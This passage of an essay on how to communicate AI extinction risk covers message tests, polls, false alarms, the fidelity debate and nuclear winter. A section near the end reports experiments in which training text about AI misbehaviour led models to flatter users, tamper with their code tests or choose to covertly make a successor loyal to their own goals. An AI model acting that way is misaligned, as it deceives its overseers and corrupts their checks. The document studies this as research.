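This method, called maximum difference scaling, ranks messages against one another. In its simplest form, a message's score is the number of times people chose it as most compelling, minus the number of times they chose it as least compelling, divided by the number of times they saw it. If 100 people saw a message, and 20 chose it as most compelling and 35 as least compelling, it would score −0.15. Since people pick one of each in every question, some messages must score below zero even if all 18 would persuade people. The test therefore shows that people found extinction messages less compelling than messages about jobs, but it does not show that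 extinction messages fail to persuade.

Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. One line about an AI therapist sharply lowered the mental health average, which would otherwise have been about zero. Participants only reported which message they found compelling, and nobody checked whether they later signed anything.

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages persuade poorly partly because people defend themselves against reminders of death. They cite terror management theory, which holds that such reminders make people cling to their self-esteem and worldview. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for three of the theory's predictions about fear appeals that mention death. Another proposed explanation, that people struggle to relate to something no one has experienced, may be stronger. Nuclear war seems to be a counterexample, since the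 1983 television film *The Day After* is often credited with changing minds about it. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima, and that many had lived through the Second World War.

They say openly that they want to mobilise the public and create demand for regulation. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. These aims and affiliations don't invalidate the test, and campaigners worried about extinction had some reason to hope for the opposite result. But they were looking for what persuades, and a persuasive message can mislead. They note that stories about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot may make people think such deaths are more common than they are. They then recommend vivid stories of present-day harm to make AI a political issue, "regardless of how common they may be".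 A campaign that followed this advice without saying how common such cases are would leave the wrong overall impression.

A group could also mislead its supporters if it wants a law mainly to prevent extinction but talks to the public only about jobs. Supporters may not know the group's main reason for wanting the law. A group that cares about both can avoid this by saying so.

### What the polls asked

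Polls on AI and human extinction seem to contradict one another, largely because they ask different questions. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) asked whether extinction was likely. YouGov has asked since 2023 how concerned people are, if at all, "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". The September 2026 poll for Politico offered several levels of risk. These American polls are among the most quoted:

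| Poll | Dates | Sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| YouGov | 2023 | 20,810 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 9 to 15 May 2023 | 4,415 adults | AI poses risks to humanity | 61% |
| Politico | 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or there is a significant or moderate risk that it will | 63% |

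One person could consistently give all four answers, or only three of them. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone, which was the median answer among the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024. She would not call extinction likely. She would probably say she is concerned, AI poses risks to humanity, and the risk of destruction is at least moderate.

"Concerned" is the hardest of these words to interpret. A comment on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that YouGov's question is ambiguous. People may report how worried they are, given how likely they think extinction is, or they may report how bad extinction would be, and almost everyone thinks it would be very bad. Answers also depend on the options offered. When YouGov (2026) let people choose any words that described their feelings about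 advances in AI, 47 percent chose "concerned" and 54 percent chose "cautious". Some of those who chose "cautious" might have chosen "somewhat concerned" if that had been the mildest worried answer.

Other well-known polls are not about extinction. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 55 percent of the 1,397 adults Quinnipiac telephoned in March 2026 expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. People could give that answer because they worry about their jobs or electricity bills.

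Headlines about the Politico poll reported a judgement about risk as an emotion. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) changed Politico's "say" to "fear", and Landymore (2026) went further with *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The largest group within the 63 percent, 26 percent of respondents, saw a "moderate" risk. Without them, the figure would be 37 percent. People can consider something moderately risky, such as driving, without being terrified of it.

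The Argument made a different mistake in its title, which treated voters as not caring about AI if they left it out of their top two issues. The poll asked only for two, so this would include someone who put AI third, after the cost of living and health care. Even so, belief in the danger seems to have had little to do with political priorities, as the research on efficacy might lead one to expect. Of all voters, 27 percent thought extinction likely, and 25 percent thought so but did not put AI in their top two. That leaves about 2 percent who thought extinction likely and ranked AI that high, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Among all voters, 6 percent put AI in their top two. Some people may also have said "likely" without thinking much about it.

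### Whether coverage caused the concern

The Politico poll took place less than a week after Coxon resigned, while his warning was still in the news. A single poll cannot show that the coverage raised the figures, because detecting a rise requires asking the same question at different times.

In YouGov's polls, the share of respondents who were concerned fell from 46 percent in early 2023 to 43 percent that November (YouGov 2023; 1,989 adults) and 36 percent by the end of 2024 (1,110 adults, according to MarketingProfs). It then rose during 2025. In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that concern had risen among liberals from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent, but had barely changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 percent.

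Conservatives did not become more worried, as they should have if the coverage had frightened everyone who saw it. They may have seen different coverage, or followed a president who called the danger a hoax. The parties had also begun to move apart before Coxon resigned. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) describes a June survey on a broader question, whether people are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Democrats who were more concerned rose from 46 to 56 percent, while the share of Republicans fell from 59 to 49 percent. These changes cancelled out, so the national figure was 52 percent in both years.

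Other things could have raised concern by September, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, fights over data centres and fears about jobs. Concern can also drive coverage, since editors cover what already worries their audience. Surveying the same people before and after the coverage, and recording what they had read, would give better evidence. An experiment like the one by Hoes and Gilardi gives stronger evidence about cause because it assigns headlines at random, but weaker evidence about the effects of real news, which people choose for themselves and discuss with their friends.

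### False alarms and credibility

People who warn about AI may lose their audience if their predictions prove wrong. In the essay, Ball already holds the industry's past mistakes against it, and reviewers of Yudkowsky's book still bring up his old forecast about nanotechnology.

The long record of weather warnings can be used to test whether false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. In the United States, about three in four tornado warnings are false alarms. In 2009, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher rate of false alarms. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in that rate went with 12 to 29 percent more deaths. This fits the fable, although the areas may have differed in other ways too.

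JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States for a study published in 2019. People's beliefs about the false alarm rate for tornado warnings were unrelated to the actual rate in their county, and the actual rate did not predict whether they said they would take shelter. In 2015, Joseph Ripberger and colleagues had found that people who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the weather service less and were less inclined to respond. That study counted missed tornadoes as well as false alarms as inaccuracies, so staying silent to protect one's reputation is also risky.

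An experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn suggests that stating probabilities can help remedy the effects of false alarms. Over many simulated nights, participants decided whether to treat a town's roads against ice, using advice that was sometimes wrong. False alarms made people follow the advice less, and reducing them slightly made little difference. People made better decisions when they were also given the probability of freezing. Someone told that there is a 30 percent chance of freezing is less likely to feel deceived by a warm night than someone told that the roads will freeze.

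The same should apply to AI forecasts, as long as people include the probability when they repeat them. Everyone still being alive in 2036 would not refute Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent. But a reader who remembers only "AI researcher says we will all be dead" will count the forecast as a failure.

Tornado warnings also differ from AI warnings in how easily people can check them. A tornado warning usually expires within an hour or so, and people in tornado-prone areas hear several a year, so they can learn how reliable the warnings are. A warning that AI could kill everyone has no expiry date. A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. Programmers spent years fixing computers that could not handle the year 2000, and when little went wrong, many people decided the problem had been exaggerated. Experts still argue about how much of the work was necessary. If governments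 slow AI development and no disaster follows, it will be almost impossible to settle whether the slowdown was necessary.

So far, the public has not lost patience over one slipped forecast. Months after newspapers reported that *AI 2027* had been "postponed", YouGov found that 61 percent of liberals were concerned. Officials may be less patient, if Marcus described Krishnan's anger correctly.

### Anxiety

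Accurate warnings can still hurt people who hear them. There is little good evidence about AI warnings, and the closest comes from research on climate change. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Fifty-nine percent were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45 percent said their feelings about it negatively affected their daily lives. The survey relied on self-reports rather than medical diagnoses, and it could not separate the effect of warnings from the effect of heatwaves, floods and disappointment with governments.

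The amount of coverage people take in may also matter. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, Alison Holman and colleagues found that people who spent six or more hours a day following the news reported more acute stress than people who were at or near the bombing. Anxious people may seek out more news, so the coverage did not necessarily cause the stress. The finding also may not carry over to forecasts about AI, which don't produce the images a bombing does.

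Young people who worry about AI may be thinking mainly about work. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey of five countries, 60 percent of students were concerned that they would struggle to find a job in a world with AI, and 57 percent felt daunted by the future. A campaign spokesman could not honestly cite either figure as evidence that extinction warnings had or had not harmed students.

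There is a little evidence that acting with others helps. Sarah Schwartz and colleagues (2022) surveyed 284 American students and found that climate anxiety was associated with symptoms of depression. The link was weaker among students who took part in collective action, such as campaigning, but individual efforts such as recycling made no clear difference to it. People with better mental health may be more able to campaign. If the benefit is real, telling frightened readers how to join a public consultation or a local group might help them, even when nobody can say whether joining will reduce the risk from AI.

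## The choice between reaching many people and keeping the detail

Communicators can usually reach more people with an argument about catastrophic AI risk by leaving more of it out. A television interview might reach a million viewers but leave time for only one sentence of the argument, while an evening seminar might take twenty people through every premise. People in the effective altruism movement have debated this trade-off since at least 2017, at first over the movement's ideas about charity and careers.

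### The fidelity model

The best-known case for keeping the detail comes from Vaughan (2017), in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, a post he wrote for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs many of the movement's conferences and its online forum. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The ideas are detailed and depend on one another.
2. Some channels preserve much more of that detail than others.
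3. An idea that loses its detail becomes a different idea, and people then repeat the different one.
4. People who dislike the distorted version are harder to win over later, so it reduces the number who might ever accept the original.
5. It is therefore better to use channels that preserve the detail, even if they reach fewer people.

Vaughan judges a channel by how many ideas it can carry, how deeply a speaker can explain them, whether the setting is one where people change their minds, and whether the speaker can learn what people misunderstood and adjust. A heated political argument on Twitter does badly on all of these, and a long private conversation does well. So CEA moved away from the mass media and towards conferences, local groups, books, podcasts and academic work.

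MacAskill's main example is "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. He had written a 15-page philosophy paper about it, which dealt with complications such as whether someone else would have done the job anyway, but the press version was "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

Headlines like that one are evidence for the third premise, as are the experiments with chains of people described earlier. Vaughan has much less evidence for the fourth premise, which Todd also relied on when he argued for delaying translations. The conclusion doesn't follow without that premise, because a distorted message matters little if it does no lasting harm.

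Suppose a newspaper article leaves 20,000 readers with roughly the right idea and 100,000 with a wrong one, while a series of seminars leaves 140 people with the right idea and 20 with a wrong one. The article is the better choice unless each wrong impression does at least about a fifth as much harm as each right impression does good. Nobody has measured that ratio, and it must vary from idea to idea. Someone who misunderstands advice about giving to effective charities will probably still give to charity, but someone who thinks AI warnings refer to killer robots from films may ignore a serious warning later.

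### Objections to the model, and CEA's change of mind

The forum user Arepo (2022) complained in *Revisiting EA's media policy* that effective altruists had adopted the policy without discussing its downsides or collecting any data. Arepo's counterexample is the animal rights movement, which grew out of Peter Singer's philosophical argument for animal welfare and changed that argument considerably. Under the fidelity model this change was a distortion, but Arepo thinks animals gained a great deal from it.

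Arepo also argued that avoiding journalists leaves a movement's critics to describe it. When a journalist from The Economist asked to visit a Blackpool hotel that housed effective altruists, Arepo first agreed, then took a friend's advice and turned the journalist away at the door. The article came out anyway. It mentioned that none of the residents had been keen to talk and ended with a local hotelier's complaint about the noise.

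Several people who replied to Arepo defended the caution. One said that almost everyone he knew who had given such interviews in the previous ten years regretted it, because the journalists had twisted their words. Others had been happy with their interviews. Another person suggested, half as a joke, flipping a coin to decide whether to accept each interview and then comparing the coverage. That would be a good test, but nobody seems to have run it. Without that comparison, people who regret an interview can't tell whether the article would have been worse if they had declined.

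The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has changed its approach to publicity considerably since 2017. In 2022, shortly before MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a post on behalf of staff at CEA and two other organisations, *EA will likely get more attention soon*, conceded that the movement had "missed out on opportunities" by seeking little coverage. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's most prominent donors, and much of the coverage that followed was hostile. By June 2023, according to *How CEA's communications team is thinking about EA*, CEA planned to avoid courting newspapers but to state on its own channels what the movement stood for.

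In its March 2025 strategy for the next two years, the Centre for Effective Altruism admitted that "we've let critics define us" and promised to address a wider audience. A year later, its *Building sustainable momentum* reported strong growth in its own programmes but no real results yet from its efforts to improve the movement's reputation among outsiders. The Centre had wanted seven communications staff by the end of 2025 but had three. It was also exploring how to achieve "breakthrough media moments", although its *Models of Community Building*, still on its website that April, described the mass media as low in fidelity.

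This history doesn't prove that the original policy was a mistake. FTX would have brought bad publicity even to a movement with excellent press relations. *Why social media algorithms are actively hurting EA*, a more recent post, illustrates the remaining doubt. Its author is confident that the big platforms strip out nuance, but "highly uncertain" how much outreach is worth the loss.

### The case for bluntness

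People who expect AI to kill everyone within a few years think they can't build a movement slowly, the way people who promote charity can. Some of them have concluded that they should warn as many people as possible, as plainly as possible.

In its communications strategy, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) argues that a mild warning gives politicians and the public no reason to support the drastic law it wants. MIRI wants the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Politicians usually settle for compromises, and MIRI thinks a compromise here would leave the danger in place. It expects them to pass strong enough laws only if they understand that the technology would kill them and their children. The public has to understand this too, because elected politicians want to please voters.

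MIRI also appeals to honesty, saying that many people at other organisations agree with it in private but tone down their views in public. Coxon later said something similar of executives and senior researchers at AI companies. If that is true, the public is getting a false picture of what these people believe, and their caution makes anyone who speaks candidly sound more extreme.

Communicators can be blunt about the risk without trying to frighten people as much as possible. According to *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, a post by a new staff member, MIRI's staff try to sound "exactly as alarmed as the situation warrants (and no more)" and label their conjectures.

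MIRI accepts that some people will stop inviting it to meetings, but it may lose less from this than its critics expect. ControlAI, a campaign group that talks openly to politicians about extinction, had more than 100 British parliamentarians supporting its call for binding rules by December 2025, though nobody knows how many would have supported a milder appeal.

The weakest part of MIRI's case is the claim that only the full message will work, and MIRI offers no test of it. In the message tests described earlier, extinction was the least compelling theme, although choosing between one-line messages requires much less understanding than MIRI hopes people will reach. A candid speaker still has to mention that most AI researchers give much lower probabilities of extinction than MIRI does.

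### The case for assessed evidence first

The alternative is to persuade specialists first, then reach everyone else through an assessment of the evidence. Specialists can find mistakes before millions of people have heard them. Officials need evidence they can defend when an industry lawyer attacks it. If specialists haven't accepted a warning, opponents can easily answer it by quoting a different expert. Even MIRI agrees with part of this, and wants to keep arguing with very technical audiences because only they can hold it to a high standard.

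The campaign against CFCs, the gases once common in spray cans, is an encouraging example. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in Nature that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, and then took their case to the public. The US National Academy of Sciences broadly supported them in 1976, and the United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978. But CFCs were a far easier problem than AI, because manufacturers could find substitutes and scientists could measure ozone.

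The main drawback of expert assessments is that they are slow. AI Impacts took 21 months to publish its latest survey, and the International AI Safety Report appears about once a year. Someone who thinks people could lose control of AI within two years might reasonably not want to wait for the next edition. Assessments can also obscure how much experts disagree by using wording that all of them can accept.

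### Nuclear winter

Carl Sagan, an astronomer and probably the best-known scientist on American television, publicized the idea of "nuclear winter" before the technical paper was published. In 1983 he and four colleagues calculated that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to freeze much of the land. He described this on 30 October in Parade, a Sunday newspaper supplement with a circulation of more than 20 million. The paper appeared in Science on 23 December, so for almost eight weeks Parade's readers had no paper to check. About a hundred scientists had already critiqued the work at a closed meeting that April.

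The paper estimated that temperatures on land could fall to between −15 and −25°C. Its model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, without geography, seasons or the moderating effect of the oceans, which the paper acknowledged. Later work changed the picture more than once:

- In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported in Foreign Affairs that a three-dimensional model gave much milder cooling. They thought the probability of the most apocalyptic global outcomes was now "vanishingly low".
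- In 1990 Sagan's team lowered its own estimates of the average cooling but maintained that the basic physics was right.
- In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model and found that smoke from a war between the United States and Russia could stay in the upper atmosphere for years, with catastrophic cooling.
- In 2018 a group at Los Alamos National Laboratory calculated that a war between India and Pakistan would send far less soot high into the atmosphere than Robock's group had assumed, and so would have little effect on the climate.

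Scientists still disagree about how much would burn in a nuclear war and how high the smoke would rise, so saying that nuclear winter was debunked is as misleading as saying that science has proved it.

Sagan's reputation suffered in the meantime. The atmospheric scientist Kerry Emanuel wrote in Nature in 1986 that the research had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt farming across South Asia. Most of the smoke stayed too low to do this, and he later listed the prediction among his mistakes.

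Historians do not treat the episode as a simple lesson against going public. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how publishing first in *Parade* annoyed colleagues and helped opponents present the theory as politics. They regard the later revisions as a normal part of science. Lawrence Badash, in *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), shows that the Defense Department used the warning to justify its arms build-up, which it claimed would prevent nuclear war and therefore nuclear winter, although Sagan wanted deep cuts in nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, however, said in 2000 that the models had been a great stimulus to act, though a politician's memory is weak evidence of why he signed a treaty.

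Supporters of the arms build-up had reason to attack the theory whenever it appeared, so waiting eight weeks might have changed little. Sagan could more easily have given his critics less to attack by first presenting the public with a range of temperatures and a plain statement of what the model left out. The milder results of 1986 would then have looked more like a refinement than a refutation.

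### Whether the warnings help to build the danger

Some people think even accurate warnings could make AI more dangerous, because ambitious people who hear that a technology could overpower humanity also learn how powerful it might be. In 2015 Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" on his blog and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. That December he helped found OpenAI. In 2023 he wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in artificial general intelligence, helped DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

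Altman may have been teasing a critic, and he didn't say how much later the companies would have started without Yudkowsky. Researchers were also making rapid progress in machine learning for other reasons. But the warnings clearly drew in some of the people who went on to build advanced AI. This effect is probably weaker today, since few investors still need to be told that AI might be powerful. Governments may be more susceptible to it. The claim that "whoever builds superintelligence first will rule the world" gives a government a reason to hurry, while the claim that "nobody knows how to control it" gives it a reason to stop. A careful writer will avoid implying the first claim when the evidence supports only the second.

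#### Stories of hostile AI in training data

Companies pretrain language models on internet text that includes novels about murderous computers and essays on loss of control. A model might learn from these works that an AI system is the kind of character that deceives people. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

A group at Anthropic that included Evan Hubinger tested a version of the idea in January 2025. It trained a model on invented documents which said that Anthropic's Claude models often engage in reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how people score their work. The documents discussed this behaviour without demonstrating it. After training, the model was more likely to flatter users and sometimes tampered with the tests for its own code. Further training, similar to what commercial models receive, removed the most serious behaviour but left some traces.

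In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch on different mixtures of text. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of imaginary situations. In one, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. For some situations, the researchers had added similar stories to the training text. They added none for the others, to see whether any effect of the stories would spread.

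| Training text | Bad choices, questions with matching stories | Bad choices, questions kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text, plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Extra stories of bad behaviour had a small effect, which did not spread to the other questions. A model that guessed at random would make the bad choice half the time, so 45 and 51 percent are both close to guessing. Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, but the filter removed about 9 percent of the documents, including science fiction and ordinary discussion of AI. The result therefore doesn't show that warnings caused the bad choices. Stories in which AI systems behaved well had by far the largest effect.

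Some of the effect lasted after Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training in helpfulness and safety. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made the bad choice 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the one that had seen the good stories. Oddly, the model that had seen extra bad stories now did better than the ordinary one. But when researchers added bad stories only near the end of the initial training, the harm persisted.

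These models had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), far fewer than the leading commercial systems. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per mixture, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task. The added stories totaled billions of words, so a single essay about loss of control would make almost no difference. AI companies choose the training text, so they can do far more about the problem than writers. They could add good examples without asking anyone to stop publishing warnings. Many of the good examples in this experiment described an AI system that considered a harmful act and rejected it.

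### What viewer minutes leave out

To choose between a wide audience and a detailed message, it helps to know what each achieves. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to compare YouTube channels about AI safety the way the charity evaluator GiveWell compares charities. They multiplied a video's views by its length and by the share of it that people watched. They then weighted the result by how influential the audience was, how well the video conveyed an important message, and how closely that message matched the one the donor wanted to spread.

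For example, if a ten-minute video gets 100,000 views and people watch a third of it on average, the total is about 333,000 viewer minutes. If the video cost $10,000, that is 33 minutes per dollar. Multiplying by an audience weight of 4 and the other two weights, 0.5 and 0.75, gives 50 "quality-adjusted" minutes per dollar. With an audience weight of 12, the score would be 150 for the same viewing time.

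By this measure, good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, while paying YouTube to promote existing videos would buy about 8 unadjusted minutes. The comparison favors the channels because only their figure includes the weights. The data were also uncertain. One creator replied that his score should be 389 instead of 18, mostly because the estimate of his viewing time was far too low. Abramovitch and Chen welcomed corrections to the data but defended their estimate of his costs. They had published their spreadsheet so that people could change the weights, and warned that their results were averages and did not show what an additional dollar would buy.

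Warnings about estimates of reach are easily left out. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* advertises "attention arbitrage" in which each dollar "yields approximately 120 viewer minutes", but new creators may do much worse than the average of established ones.

The larger problem is that view counts don't measure understanding. Percy, who commented on the estimates, said YouTube has no data on whether viewers understood a video, changed their beliefs or did anything differently, so he thought "cost per view" would be a more accurate description. Lucia, another commenter, suggested tracing how money leads to videos and how videos lead to changes in the world. A video with fewer views can lead to more action. One on the channel Siliconversations, which repeatedly urged viewers to email their representatives, reportedly led to more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views. Another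 video, made with ControlAI, had 1.4 million views and reportedly led to far fewer emails.

Emails still don't show whether people believed something true. The formula has no penalty for false beliefs, so a misleading video could score very well if it moved viewers towards the donor's preferred conclusion. A better study would randomly assign people to watch either a video or something unrelated. A week later, researchers would ask both groups who made the main claim, how likely that person said the outcome was, and by when. The difference between the groups' answers would show how many accurate and false beliefs the video produced.

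### Layered messages

A communicator can partly avoid choosing between reach and detail by publishing the same message at several lengths. MIRI distinguishes "wave" content, such as social media posts and interviews, from "rock" content, such as books and websites, and hopes people will go from one to the other. Its 2024 plans included a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference for the complications the book had to omit. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book has an online supplement of this kind.

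Most people will see only the shortest version, as the data on sharing without clicking suggest, so it has to be accurate without the others. For AI Impacts' latest survey, the layers might look like this:

| Layer | Text |
|---|---|
| Short claim | About half of the AI researchers who answered a 2024 survey gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. |
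| Qualifiers | About one in ten of those invited replied. The other half gave a lower chance, and a quarter of the total gave 25 percent or more. The question set no deadline. |
| Full source | A link to AI Impacts' results, at the page with the exact questions and the spread of answers. |

A busy official might stop after the second layer, while a researcher could go straight to the third. Each layer can make the one above it more precise but should never contradict it. An honest message about this survey could not open with "Scientists say AI will kill us all by 2030", because the later layers would contradict the certainty, the date and the implication that most scientists agree.
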